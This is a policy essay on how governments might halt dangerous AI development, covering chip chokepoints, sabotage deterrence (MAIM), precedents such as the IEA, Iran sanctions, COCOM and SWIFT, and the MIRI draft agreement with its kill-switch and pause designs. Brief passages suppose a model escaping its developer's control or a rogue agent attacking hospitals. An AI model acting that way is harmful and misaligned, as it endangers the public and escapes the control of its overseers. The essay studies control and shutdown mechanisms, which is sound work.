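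In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech, which owns Nexperia, and Nexperia's Chinese unit to stop interfering with Nexperia's business, as Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) reported. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

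Many companies know how to make the simple chips that Nexperia produces, but China could not replace an EUV machine in 330 days. The jurisdiction problem still applies to AI. A government that takes control of a company's head office may lose control of the company's factories or data centres abroad if the host government objects.

### Rare earths, where retaliation worked

China's rare-earth controls put pressure on the United States. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. In May, its exports of rare-earth magnets were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. The United States responded late that month by cutting off China's access to chip-design software, among other goods. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports, and the United States lifted the software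 restriction.

On 9 October 2025, China went further and announced an extraterritorial rule of its own. Some foreign products would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and officials would decide case by case on licences for use in advanced chips. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On 30 October the two governments reached a truce. China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended its sanctions on subsidiaries for the same period. The US sanctions rule had preceded the Dutch order at Nexperia, but it was suspended as part of a bargain over other issues.

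China succeeded because it came much closer than the Netherlands to meeting all three of Dylan's conditions. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, earns little from them compared with the damage a shortage does abroad, and can withstand American retaliation for months. Farrell and Newman had already warned in *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs) that the United States would have to defend itself against other powers' chokepoints.

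A middle power that joined a chip embargo against China could expect similar treatment. If the United States were the target instead, China might support the embargo, but then the middle powers would be relying on one superpower to restrain the other.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers what happens when a government is willing to damage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

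Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country that built superintelligence would endanger its rivals if it lost control of it, and could dominate them if it didn't. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes. They probably could, because a very large AI project is easy to find and hard to protect. Since every government can foresee this, none should start an all-out race. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the superpowers are already in this situation, whether or not they have recognised it.

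Possible responses range from spying to covert interference to open attack, though the paper says physical attacks are probably unnecessary. To keep a crisis from spreading, governments would say in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. The paper also mentions a joint off-switch as one way to make the standoff more stable. According to the paper, the threat of sabotage would make governments more willing to accept inspections, and a voluntary moratorium would be unenforceable without that threat.

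Researchers at RAND and MIRI, among others, have questioned whether nuclear deterrence is a good model. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run that leads to superintelligence might look like any other, and an algorithmic discovery might not be visible at all. If AI had begun to speed up its own development, rivals might also have very little time to stop it after recognising the danger.

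The punishment is weaker too. Suppose a project is worth *G* if it succeeds and costs *L* if rivals disable it, which they do with probability *s*. Starting the project is worthwhile if

(1 − *s*) × *G* > *s* × *L*, or *s* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a government would gain 9 from a successful project and lose only the 1 it invested if rivals sabotaged it, rivals need more than a 90% chance of disabling the project to deter it. If the punishment were instead a nuclear war in which the government would lose 991, a 0.9% chance of war would be enough. A government can also try again after sabotage. If rivals have an 80% chance of stopping each attempt, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

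Rivals could make the punishment harsher by threatening other targets, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but this would increase the risk of war between nuclear powers. A government that expected sabotage might also hide its data centres or spread them out, which would make later inspections harder. Since any one alarmed rival could act, MAIM is also exposed to the unilateralist's curse.

These objections make MAIM look unreliable as a substitute for an agreement. It is more convincing as a description of what governments might be tempted to do without one. Governments could reduce that temptation by letting rivals see that their largest data centres were running ordinary services.

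### How each use encourages substitutes

Even a successful embargo causes problems later. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, summarises an article he wrote for *Foreign Affairs* with Abraham Newman and Yeling Tan. They argue that governments are so preoccupied with the chokepoints they hold, and those that others hold over them, that they overlook what happens when everyone builds up such power at once. The result is what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which each country's attempt to protect itself makes others feel threatened, they respond in kind, and all become less secure.

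Countries other than the two superpowers now share this fear. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that great powers were treating supply chains "as vulnerabilities to be exploited" (Fishman, 2026, *How to Fight an Economic War*). *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that China has less reason to invade Taiwan while TSMC's fabs need Dutch machines, German optics, Japanese chemicals and American software. Every export control gives China another reason to develop its own versions of these, and once it has them, it would lose less by invading.

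How long a chokepoint lasts after its holder uses it depends on how hard the product is to replace.

| What the holder withheld | From when | What the other side achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese rare earths, from Japan | 2010 | Japan cut China's share of its imports from about 90% to about 60% over roughly a decade |
| Dutch EUV machines, from China | 2019 | A prototype by late 2025, but no working chips from it at that time |
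| European wafers, from Nexperia's Chinese unit | 2025 | Local supply after 330 days, according to the unit |

Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working EUV machine before 2030. China made chip self-sufficiency a national goal in 2015, before most of the American controls, so the controls accelerated an existing programme.

For a coordinated shutdown, when substitutes arrive matters more than whether they eventually do. If the dangerous period in AI comes within the next few years, a substitute that arrives in 2030 may be too late to undermine an embargo. But governments that use the same chokepoints in ordinary trade disputes encourage other countries to prepare, which may make the chokepoints less useful in an emergency.

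### Europe's technology sovereignty package

Europe is a test of whether allies respond in the same way as rivals. The European Commission's 2026 technology sovereignty package combines a second Chips Act with a Cloud and AI Development Act. The two acts are meant to expand chipmaking and data centres in Europe and make it less dependent on foreign suppliers.

Some of the motivation fits Farrell's argument. When asked how to prevent another disruption like the one at Nexperia, the Dutch government pointed to the second Chips Act. The International Criminal Court's email trouble and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models gave Europeans further reasons to distrust American suppliers. But coercion is only part of the explanation, because the EU adopted its first Chips Act in 2023 largely in response to the pandemic's chip shortages.

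Europe has also responded more defensively than the security dilemma would suggest, mainly by trying to reduce other countries' leverage over it. Farrell notes that the division of powers between the EU and its members makes it hard for Europe to build its own chokepoints.

Europe's progress is likely to be slow. The EU's first Chips Act aimed for Europe to produce 20% of the world's chips by 2030, but in July 2024 the European Commission forecast only 11.7%. Chatham House says most EU members still depend overwhelmingly on American companies for cloud services and frontier models, and doubts that the EU will become a leader in frontier AI.

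If the package succeeds, the United States would be less able to carry out a worldwide shutdown by giving orders to its own companies, and would depend more on Europe's consent.

### When acting alone could still be justified

The case for acting alone is strongest when a government stops a dangerous system on its own territory. The government has the authority to do so, the harm could spread while it waited for others, and it can restart the system if the alarm proves false. The June 2026 order had some of these advantages, since the US government issued it to an American company and could reverse it. The order would have been easier to defend if officials had published their evidence and if it had affected fewer users.

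Withholding exports is harder to justify because it harms people in other countries, but governments are generally free to restrict dangerous goods. A few holders might reasonably stop chip production for several months if they had good evidence of danger and needed time to negotiate a halt, but they would have to explain what would end the embargo. Pham and Scholten recommend that export controls have an expiry date and clear conditions for removal, which would also give the target less reason to assume it must replace the product permanently.

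Disabling a project in another country requires much stronger grounds. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would recognise a right to narrow, targeted cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, but only if other methods had failed. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments also accept it against an imminent one if no peaceful means remain. Behrens and colleagues would extend this reasoning to extremely dangerous AI research. Without an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, a government that disabled a foreign project would have difficulty showing that a training run was an attack, or that it had no time to do anything else.

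A country considering an attack on another country's AI project could in most cases warn that government first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. The country running the project would be among the first in danger, so if its leaders believed the warning, they could stop the project themselves. A warning would be less useful if they were seeking dominance, because it would give them time to protect the project. An attack might then be the only way to stop it, but the attacker would have to be confident that it had understood the project correctly, that the attack would work, and that the retaliation would do less harm than the AI.

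## What earlier standing agreements show about joint action

Governments would have less reason to act alone if they could rely on a standing agreement that fixes in advance who decides on a shutdown, on what evidence, and what each party must then do. But governments have to make far greater sacrifices when they carry out such an agreement than when they sign it. Agreements on oil, sanctions, export controls and bank messages have all faced this problem.

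### Why others may not believe a promise

Suppose five countries have promised to shut down their AI in an emergency. Each country loses 10 by shutting down, and its shutdown reduces the danger by an amount worth 6 to each of the five. If all keep their promise, each gains 30 and loses 10. But a country that breaks its promise immediately avoids the loss of 10 and gives up only 6 in benefit, because most of the benefit of its shutdown goes to the other four. The others can work this out beforehand, so they have little reason to believe the promise.

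Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways for leaders to make their commitments more believable. They can tie their hands, for example with a public pledge that voters would punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by paying in advance for something expensive, such as mobilising troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the same distinction to international bodies, which may bind their members or only show how serious those members are.

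In the example, a government that would lose 5 in votes or reputation by breaking its promise would shut down, because breaking the promise would save it 10 but lose it 11 in total. Money it has already spent doesn't change this calculation, because that money is gone either way. The spending is still evidence that the government intends to act, since one that didn't would be unlikely to spend the money. Some preparations also reduce the losses from a shutdown. If a country had backup systems that let its hospitals and banks work without AI, it might lose 5 instead of 10 by shutting down, and it would keep its promise even without a penalty.

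In Fearon's model, leaders can show resolve by tying their hands, so that backing down would hurt them politically at home, or by spending money up front, for example to mobilize troops. They never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that the model's logic against bluffing doesn't hold in every real case.

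Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the power to bind oneself can be a source of strength. A company, for example, can borrow money only because it can be sued. Schelling also warned against leaving room for discretion. If a government threatens to punish behaviour beyond a vague limit, both sides will later prefer to find that nobody has crossed it. The limit should therefore be clear, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, and apply to acts that others can see. By this reasoning, an AI agreement should prohibit specific acts, such as disabling a monitoring system or hiding a data centre, rather than "dangerous" AI.

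Schelling also advises dividing a large promise into small ones. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to keep the other's trust. Two countries halting AI development could likewise close their training sites in ten stages and check each stage before starting the next. This would not work in an emergency, when every site might have to stop at once.

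Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that governments seldom tie their hands, because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. Every alliance since 1945 has had wording that lets a member stay out of a war without violating the treaty. NATO's treaty, for example, commits each member to take such action "as it deems necessary". Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called a doomsday machine, did not let a computer start a nuclear war. According to Reiter, governments prefer sunk costs, which leave them free to change their minds.

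Reiter's argument concerns war, and a mistaken shutdown lasting a few hours would do far less damage than a mistaken war. Governments might therefore accept an automatic rule for short shutdowns, but they would probably insist on being able to opt out of longer ones.

### The oil agreement with an automatic trigger

The International Energy Agency (IEA), founded after the 1973 oil crisis, has an automatic rule. Its treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, requires members to keep emergency oil reserves, now equal to 90 days of net imports, and to have a plan ready to cut consumption.

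If the members together lose, or can expect to lose, oil supplies equal to 7% of their normal consumption, each must cut its consumption by 7% and share the available oil according to a formula. If the loss reaches 12%, each must cut by 10%. If a single member is badly short, a separate rule requires the others to share oil with it.

The agency's permanent staff determine whether the loss has reached the threshold. Government representatives then have up to eight days, in four 48-hour steps, to review the finding. After the review, the measures go ahead even if the governments can't agree, unless a special majority votes to stop them. Members have 15 days to carry out the measures.

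Stopping the measures takes 60% of the weighted votes and, in the 2022 version of the treaty, at least 23 of 30 countries. Any eight countries can therefore keep them going. Each country has three votes plus a number based on its oil consumption. The United States has 45 of the 190 votes, so it can't stop the measures by itself.

The sharing formula also penalizes members that fail to prepare. It calculates each country's share as if the country were drawing on the reserves it was supposed to keep, even if they don't exist. Suppose a country normally uses 100 units of oil a day, may use 93 during the emergency, and is supposed to take 10 of them from its reserves. The formula entitles it to 83 units from other sources. If its tanks are empty, it has to manage with 83, without anyone having to accuse it or impose a fine.

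IEA members have acted together in six emergencies, in 1991, 2005, 2011, 2022 (twice) and 2026. Each time, they used a more flexible procedure to put extra oil on the market and did not use the compulsory cuts or the sharing formula.

The IEA's 2026 action was its largest. War in the Middle East had sharply reduced traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, and on 11 March the members unanimously agreed to make 400 million barrels available, compared with 182 million after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Each country contributed according to its circumstances; the United States offered 172 million barrels and Japan 80 million, as Enerdata reported. By 15 March, the contributions listed by the IEA (2026) totaled about 412 million barrels.

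The strait had carried about 20 million barrels a day, so the release could replace its normal traffic for 20 days. The IEA called the release a significant buffer but considered reopening the strait more important.

This record supports Reiter. Governments wrote an automatic rule and then, in every emergency, chose a procedure that left them more freedom. But they could choose quickly because they had already paid for the reserves. Contributions were also roughly proportional to oil consumption. The United States contributed 43% of the target and holds 42 of the 100 votes that the treaty assigns by consumption.

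### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 Security Council resolution on Iran also made action the default. The old sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint by a party to the nuclear agreement, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto, since a veto would bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on continuing the relief, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed a delay, which failed by the same numbers (FDD, *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions ‘Snapback’ Deadline*, 2025). The sanctions returned on 27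 September. Neither proposal received the nine votes it needed, so both would have failed even if no country had a veto.

Iran, Russia and China say the return of UN sanctions is void. They accuse the three European governments of acting in bad faith, breaking their own promises under the nuclear agreement and skipping a compulsory procedure. Under that procedure, disputes go to a joint commission, then to foreign ministers and an advisory board, before anyone may go to the Security Council. The steps Sedehi lists could take 50 days. The Europeans had started the procedure in 2020, but the commission never met. In 2025, the Europeans replied that the resolution itself requires only a notification.

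Sedehi points out that the same three governments had earlier rejected Iran's reasons for reducing its compliance because Iran had not exhausted that procedure. They also had too little time for a 50-day procedure followed by a 30-day wait, because the resolution was due to expire on 18 October, 51 days after their complaint. The resolution's wording favours the Europeans, and the UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as being in force. But the Europeans gave their opponents a serious argument by leaving the procedure unfinished for five years.

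The United States had tried to use the mechanism in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement. It argued in a letter published by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution gave it a fixed right to do so, regardless of what it had done since. Most of the Council disagreed, and the sanctions did not return. A rule on who may trigger joint action therefore has to cover members that have since left the agreement.

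The reverse veto also did not protect enforcement. The committee that oversees the sanctions decides by consensus, so Russia or China can block any decision by objecting. The UN secretary-general proposed experts to monitor compliance, but the Council's members never approved them. The Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an American resolution to extend the experts' mandate, although 11 members voted for it. The sanctions formally remain, but states that reject them face little risk of an official UN finding against them.

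This suggests that governments should appoint and fund the inspectors for an AI shutdown before the first alarm. If members could still veto the inspectors afterwards, a government could lose the vote on a shutdown and then stop anyone from checking whether it had complied.

### Export controls by unanimity and by consensus

From 1950 to 1994, Western countries used a committee called COCOM to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. It had no founding treaty. Officials from up to 17 countries, including most NATO members and Japan, met in Paris, and each government enforced the decisions under its own law. Once the members had put a product on their common list, a company needed permission to sell it to the Soviet bloc, and COCOM had no emergency trigger.

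Member governments had to agree unanimously to add a product to the list or to allow an exception for an important sale. Any one of them could therefore keep a product off the list or block an important sale of a product already on it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States used its veto to refuse exceptions for the Soviet Union for most of a decade.

COCOM was weaker when a member no longer agreed with its control list. In 1957 Britain dropped the especially strict controls on China, and most other members followed. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, which the other members had not agreed to restrict. The British and French governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and the United States gave up within five months. The dispute suggests that extraterritorial rules are not a reliable substitute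 for allies' consent.

COCOM also couldn't punish cheating, so punishment was left to individual governments. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Norway's Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The sale came to light after an employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to COCOM in 1985. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine, and the US Congress barred its products from the American market for three years. By then the Soviet Union had been using the machines for several years.

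COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China or Taiwan. They agree on a control list by consensus, but each government decides alone whether to license a particular sale. Members report some of their refusals to one another, and another member may still approve a similar sale. Under COCOM any one member could stop a listed export, whereas under Wassenaar the sale can go ahead if the least strict supplier allows it.

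Wassenaar's consensus rule has also made its control list harder to update since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and others introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking tools without waiting for Wassenaar to agree. This worked because the main suppliers were willing. Wassenaar still helps governments agree on technical definitions, but it could not order an embargo on AI chips.

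### Cutting banks off from SWIFT

SWIFT is a bank-owned cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,000 financial institutions but does not move the money itself. Because it is a Belgian company, it must obey EU law, so a coalition can use it if the EU's governments agree.

The EU's member governments decide unanimously which banks to exclude, and SWIFT then disconnects them. No event triggers an exclusion automatically. In March 2012 SWIFT cut off about 30 Iranian banks, most of which returned in 2016 after the nuclear agreement took effect. The exclusion helped isolate Iran, but its separate effect is hard to measure because an oil embargo began the same year.

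Russia's invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022. Two days later the European Commission, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and three EU governments announced that they would exclude selected Russian banks from SWIFT, the interbank messaging network. An EU regulation published on 2 March named seven banks, and their exclusion took effect on 12 March, 16 days after the invasion. Disconnecting them was technically simple. Most of the delay came from reaching agreement, drafting the regulation and giving other banks time to wind up payments.

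The seven banks held roughly a quarter of the Russian banking system's assets. The EU at first spared Sberbank, the largest bank, and Gazprombank, because European customers paid for energy through them. It excluded Sberbank that June. Russia had also been preparing its own messaging system since 2014, when Western politicians first discussed excluding Russia from SWIFT. The exclusion made payments slower and more expensive, but Russian foreign trade continued through banks that were still connected and through other channels.

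In practice, SWIFT answers to more than Belgium. In November 2018, after the United States had left the Iran nuclear agreement, SWIFT again suspended some Iranian banks. The EU had not asked for this, and EU law forbade European companies to comply with the American sanctions involved. SWIFT said it acted to protect the stability of the financial system. American officials had warned that SWIFT itself could face sanctions, and the large banks that own it depend on access to dollars.

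A coalition that relies on a private chokepoint can act faster because one company can carry out the decision for everyone. But the company may also act for a powerful government outside the agreed procedure. A shutdown coalition that relied on American cloud companies would be in a similar position. The companies could cut off thousands of customers at once, but the other governments could not be sure that Washington would use them only when the coalition had voted for a shutdown.

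### Conditions for a credible agreement

These cases suggest six conditions under which other countries could reasonably expect a government to carry out its part of a joint shutdown.

| Condition | Evidence | Possible form for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | The IEA counts barrels, whereas governments argued over who could complain about Iran | A confirmed copy of a model outside its developer's control, or an undeclared site above a set number of chips |
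| Action unless members stop it | The IEA's measures and the sanctions on Iran needed no new majority | A short stop that begins at once and that a majority can cancel |
| Rehearsed execution | IEA members keep reserves and plans ready, and SWIFT can disconnect a bank quickly | Regular drills in which each country stops a few sites and restarts them |
| Shared costs | The 2026 oil contributions roughly followed consumption, whereas the EU spared banks it needed for energy | A common fund for hospitals, small companies and others that a shutdown hurts |
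| A penalty for default | The IEA's formula leaves unprepared members short, whereas COCOM relied on individual governments | Loss of new chips, or of a deposit paid in advance |
| Monitoring that no member can block | Russia and China left the Iran sanctions without UN experts | Inspectors with a fixed term and a budget paid in advance |

Some of these conditions conflict. A precise trigger is harder to dispute but easier to evade, for example by spreading hidden chips over several sites so that each stays just below the limit. An agreement could let members vote on such borderline cases, though each exception would bring back some of the discretion that Schelling warned against.

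Drills would signal some commitment, because each one interrupts real work. They would also show which orders fail. A utility might cut power to a site and find that its generators kept it running, or an official might call a foreign cloud company and find that nobody answered. A government could still perform well in every drill and refuse to act in a real emergency, so drills are better evidence of ability than of intention.

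A deposit would more directly affect whether countries intend to keep their promise. In the five-country example, a country is 4 worse off if it keeps the promise than if it breaks it. If each country paid 5 into a fund and lost it by defaulting, every country would do better to comply. The fund's managers would have to be independent of the members most likely to default. Schelling noted a related weakness in such contracts, that the parties may persuade whoever holds the penalty to release them.

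### Where the comparison with AI fails

The oil treaty allows up to 23 days for review and execution, the Iran mechanism took 30 days, and the first exclusion of Russian banks took 16. All three would be fast enough to halt development but far too slow for an emergency. An emergency would need something like the two-stage rule described earlier, in which the stop comes first and the review follows.

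In a coordinated AI shutdown, governments would also have to switch off some of their own companies' most valuable assets, and perhaps systems that their armed forces use. The earlier agreements required less of them. IEA members store oil to release in a crisis, and they can sell it when prices are high. COCOM members gave up some sales, and the main targets of the UN and SWIFT measures were foreign. Even so, governments acted to protect their own economies from much smaller costs in the pipeline dispute and with the exemption for Gazprombank.

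This stake is also very unevenly distributed. If the IEA's formula counted computing power instead of oil consumption, and 30 countries including the United States and China took part, the United States would have 75 of the 190 votes instead of 45. The other members could outvote it, but they could not switch off data centres in the United States. In an oil emergency, by contrast, they can still release their own reserves if the United States refuses.

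COCOM's members were allies with a common rival, and the IEA's members all suffer when oil is short. An AI agreement would need the United States and China to restrain themselves and each other. The Iran resolution is the closest of these precedents because the rival powers all accepted it in 2015, but ten years later they disagreed about whether its main enforcement mechanism had worked.

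## Proposed and existing agreements on halting AI

Several groups of researchers have drafted agreements that would oblige governments to halt AI development. Governments have committed to much less. The United States and China, for example, have agreed to talk, to warn each other of incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed, with a full text of 15 articles. Its members would promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, so the draft also limits training, chips and research. Members could keep using the models they already have.

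An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would appoint a director-general to run a technical body, which would track chips and set the detailed limits. The council could act only if both members agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the council could amend the agreement without their consent. It could also admit new members, such as countries with particular leverage over AI. Taiwan could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

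The rules for training depend on the number of operations:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers would need no permission.
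- Nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

The last rule covers models already above the main limit. There were between 50 and 100 of these by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many. Governments can't recall the published models, but they could make it hard to improve them much.

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, subject to the council's veto.

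Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s, the most allowed outside such a site, could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The two-year figure is shorter than the five years calculated earlier because Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a faster, less precise number format.

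Governments would have 120 days to find and register every such group, which looks optimistic even by the draft's own estimates. According to an appendix, authorities would register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of about 16 only in the second year. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would make it harder to hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

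Factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring, but any that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop. The council could also cap the world's yearly output, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another. But both council members would have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment, because a new factory could supply a country for years after it left.

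### What the two vetoes would do

The draft makes it easy to refuse a training run but hard to investigate one of the two governments that run the agreement.

Suppose the American and Chinese inspectors each recognise a dangerous training run 80% of the time, and each wrongly object to a harmless one 10% of the time. If they judge independently, at least one would object to 96% of dangerous runs and 19% of harmless ones. Letting either inspector stop a run is cautious, and a mistaken objection only delays a project. But either government could use its inspector to hold back the other's companies, and the other would probably do the same in return.

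Under the draft, a host country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours for a surprise inspection, which the draft calls a challenge inspection, but only after the council had unanimously agreed to the visit. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of a suspected site on their own territory. The council would presumably also need both countries' votes to find that a member had broken the agreement. Inspectors would be permanently present at declared sites, and each country could still rely on its own intelligence agencies, but the veto would leave a gap at undeclared sites, where cheating is most likely.

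The veto also weakens the draft's strongest safeguard. If the technical body cannot establish that chips are doing only permitted work, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. Either council member could veto that decision, even for its own data centres.

Limits on training would also need frequent revision. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP run with 10^22 FLOP after about two and a half years, or after a little over four years at the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use. The director-general could tighten the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it.

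### Enforcement and withdrawal

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI facilities.

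A single member could take such an action without the council's approval if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. It would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

This partly makes up for the vetoes, since neither the United States nor China could stop the other from acting. But it also means that a dispute between them could end in sabotage or a military attack, with both sides claiming to follow the agreement. A promise not to retaliate would be hard to rely on if the target considered the attack unjustified.

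A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. In that time it would have to hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it would remain subject to protective actions after it left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The exit rule would be more believable for a country with a few thousand chips than for the United States, which has about 72% of the world's AI computing power. A president who had decided to leave would be unlikely to disable the country's data centres first. The draft mentions but doesn't adopt stronger measures, including mutual kill switches that would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's chips. These would make leaving much less attractive, but a false alarm or a stolen key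 could destroy most of the world's AI computing power.

### A staged start

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the whole agreement at once. They describe one possible path in six stages:

1. The United States and China declare that they will avoid certain uses of AI, such as being the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They begin to track chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, tell each other about their most consequential AI systems once a year, and give notice of large training runs.
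3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking them.
4. They bring the full agreement into force, with other countries.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on jobs, security and the distribution of power.
6. Governments allow superintelligence under continued supervision.

The first two stages do not require anyone to stop training or switch anything off, but they would let governments learn where each other's chips are before anyone had to decide on a halt. The disadvantage of going slowly is that chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. Scher and colleagues also worry that governments may build secret data centres once they recognise how much AI matters.

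### Emergencies in the draft

The draft has no article on shutting down an AI system that is already running and doing harm. If a model that predates the agreement begins to attack hospitals from a declared data centre, the developer has not exceeded any limit, because nobody is training the model and the chips are registered.

Some of the draft's powers come close to covering this case. The technical body could pause a training run that showed worrying behaviour, but this model has finished training. It could have chips switched off if nobody could establish what they were doing, but here their use is known. Protective actions are for stopping superintelligence, so an ordinary rogue agent might not justify them. The time limits don't suit an emergency either. An accused government would have five days to answer a complaint, which is as long as the July breach of Hugging Face lasted.

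The agreement would still make an emergency shutdown easier. Officials would have an up-to-date list of large sites, inspectors would already be at them, and the technical body could require chips that the council can disable remotely. The United States and China could also agree on a shutdown during the crisis, but they would then have to invent the procedure while the attack continued.

Scher and colleagues focused on training because running the models of August 2025 did not seem enough to speed up AI research much. If a model could do so, they write, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would require more intrusive checks. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a new version of the draft would probably need rules for running models as well as training them.

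### Three other designs

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out the research agenda behind MIRI's off switch, the ability to halt AI on demand. The halt would be a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, lasting until researchers were justifiably confident that work could resume without catastrophe. It would go further than the later draft agreement, which lets people keep using existing models.

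Barnett and Scher compare the off switch and halt with a race led by the US government, light regulation, and a standoff based on threats of sabotage, like MAIM. They rate the off switch and halt as low in risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium for "lock-in", such as a permanent authoritarian regime. These ratings are their own judgements, and they concede that this path would be difficult to carry out. The agenda also lists about 400 research questions to help design an off switch, including how to respond to an AI emergency, but does not provide a design.

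In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a conditional treaty. Countries would agree on a compute threshold above which developers would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

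Governments might accept this more easily than an immediate halt, because they would give up nothing until auditors found a problem. But auditors would have to recognise the danger in time, and governments could disagree about what counts as "unacceptable", which is the kind of vague limit Schelling warned about. A government whose company was about to take the lead would have a strong reason to dispute the auditors' finding.

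*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem with a "compute pause button", which would prevent any training run above a set number of operations. Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI co-wrote the paper, which proposes limiting computing power rather than testing for dangerous abilities because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. An expert panel would regularly lower the limit as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

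The "pause button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues combines three kinds of control over AI chips. Chips could be designed not to exceed a limit or to work only with a licence. Registers and identity checks would show who had the chips, and export rules and production quotas would limit how many there were. They compare the system with taxation, in which the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money, and auditors look for evasion. They concede that some mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, aren't ready. They leave the diplomacy to other researchers, so the design shows how a pause could work but not how rival governments would agree to start one.

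| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers action | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | The United States and China together | Training or groups of chips above fixed limits | All members; non-members would face export controls and possibly force |
| Off switch and halt | Left open | A political decision to halt | Everyone developing or deploying frontier AI |
| Conditional treaty | A network of AI safety institutes | An audit that finds unacceptable risk | Developers above the compute threshold in member countries |
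| Compute pause button | Regulators, advised by an expert panel | A training run above the compute threshold | Chipmakers, data centres and buyers of computing power |

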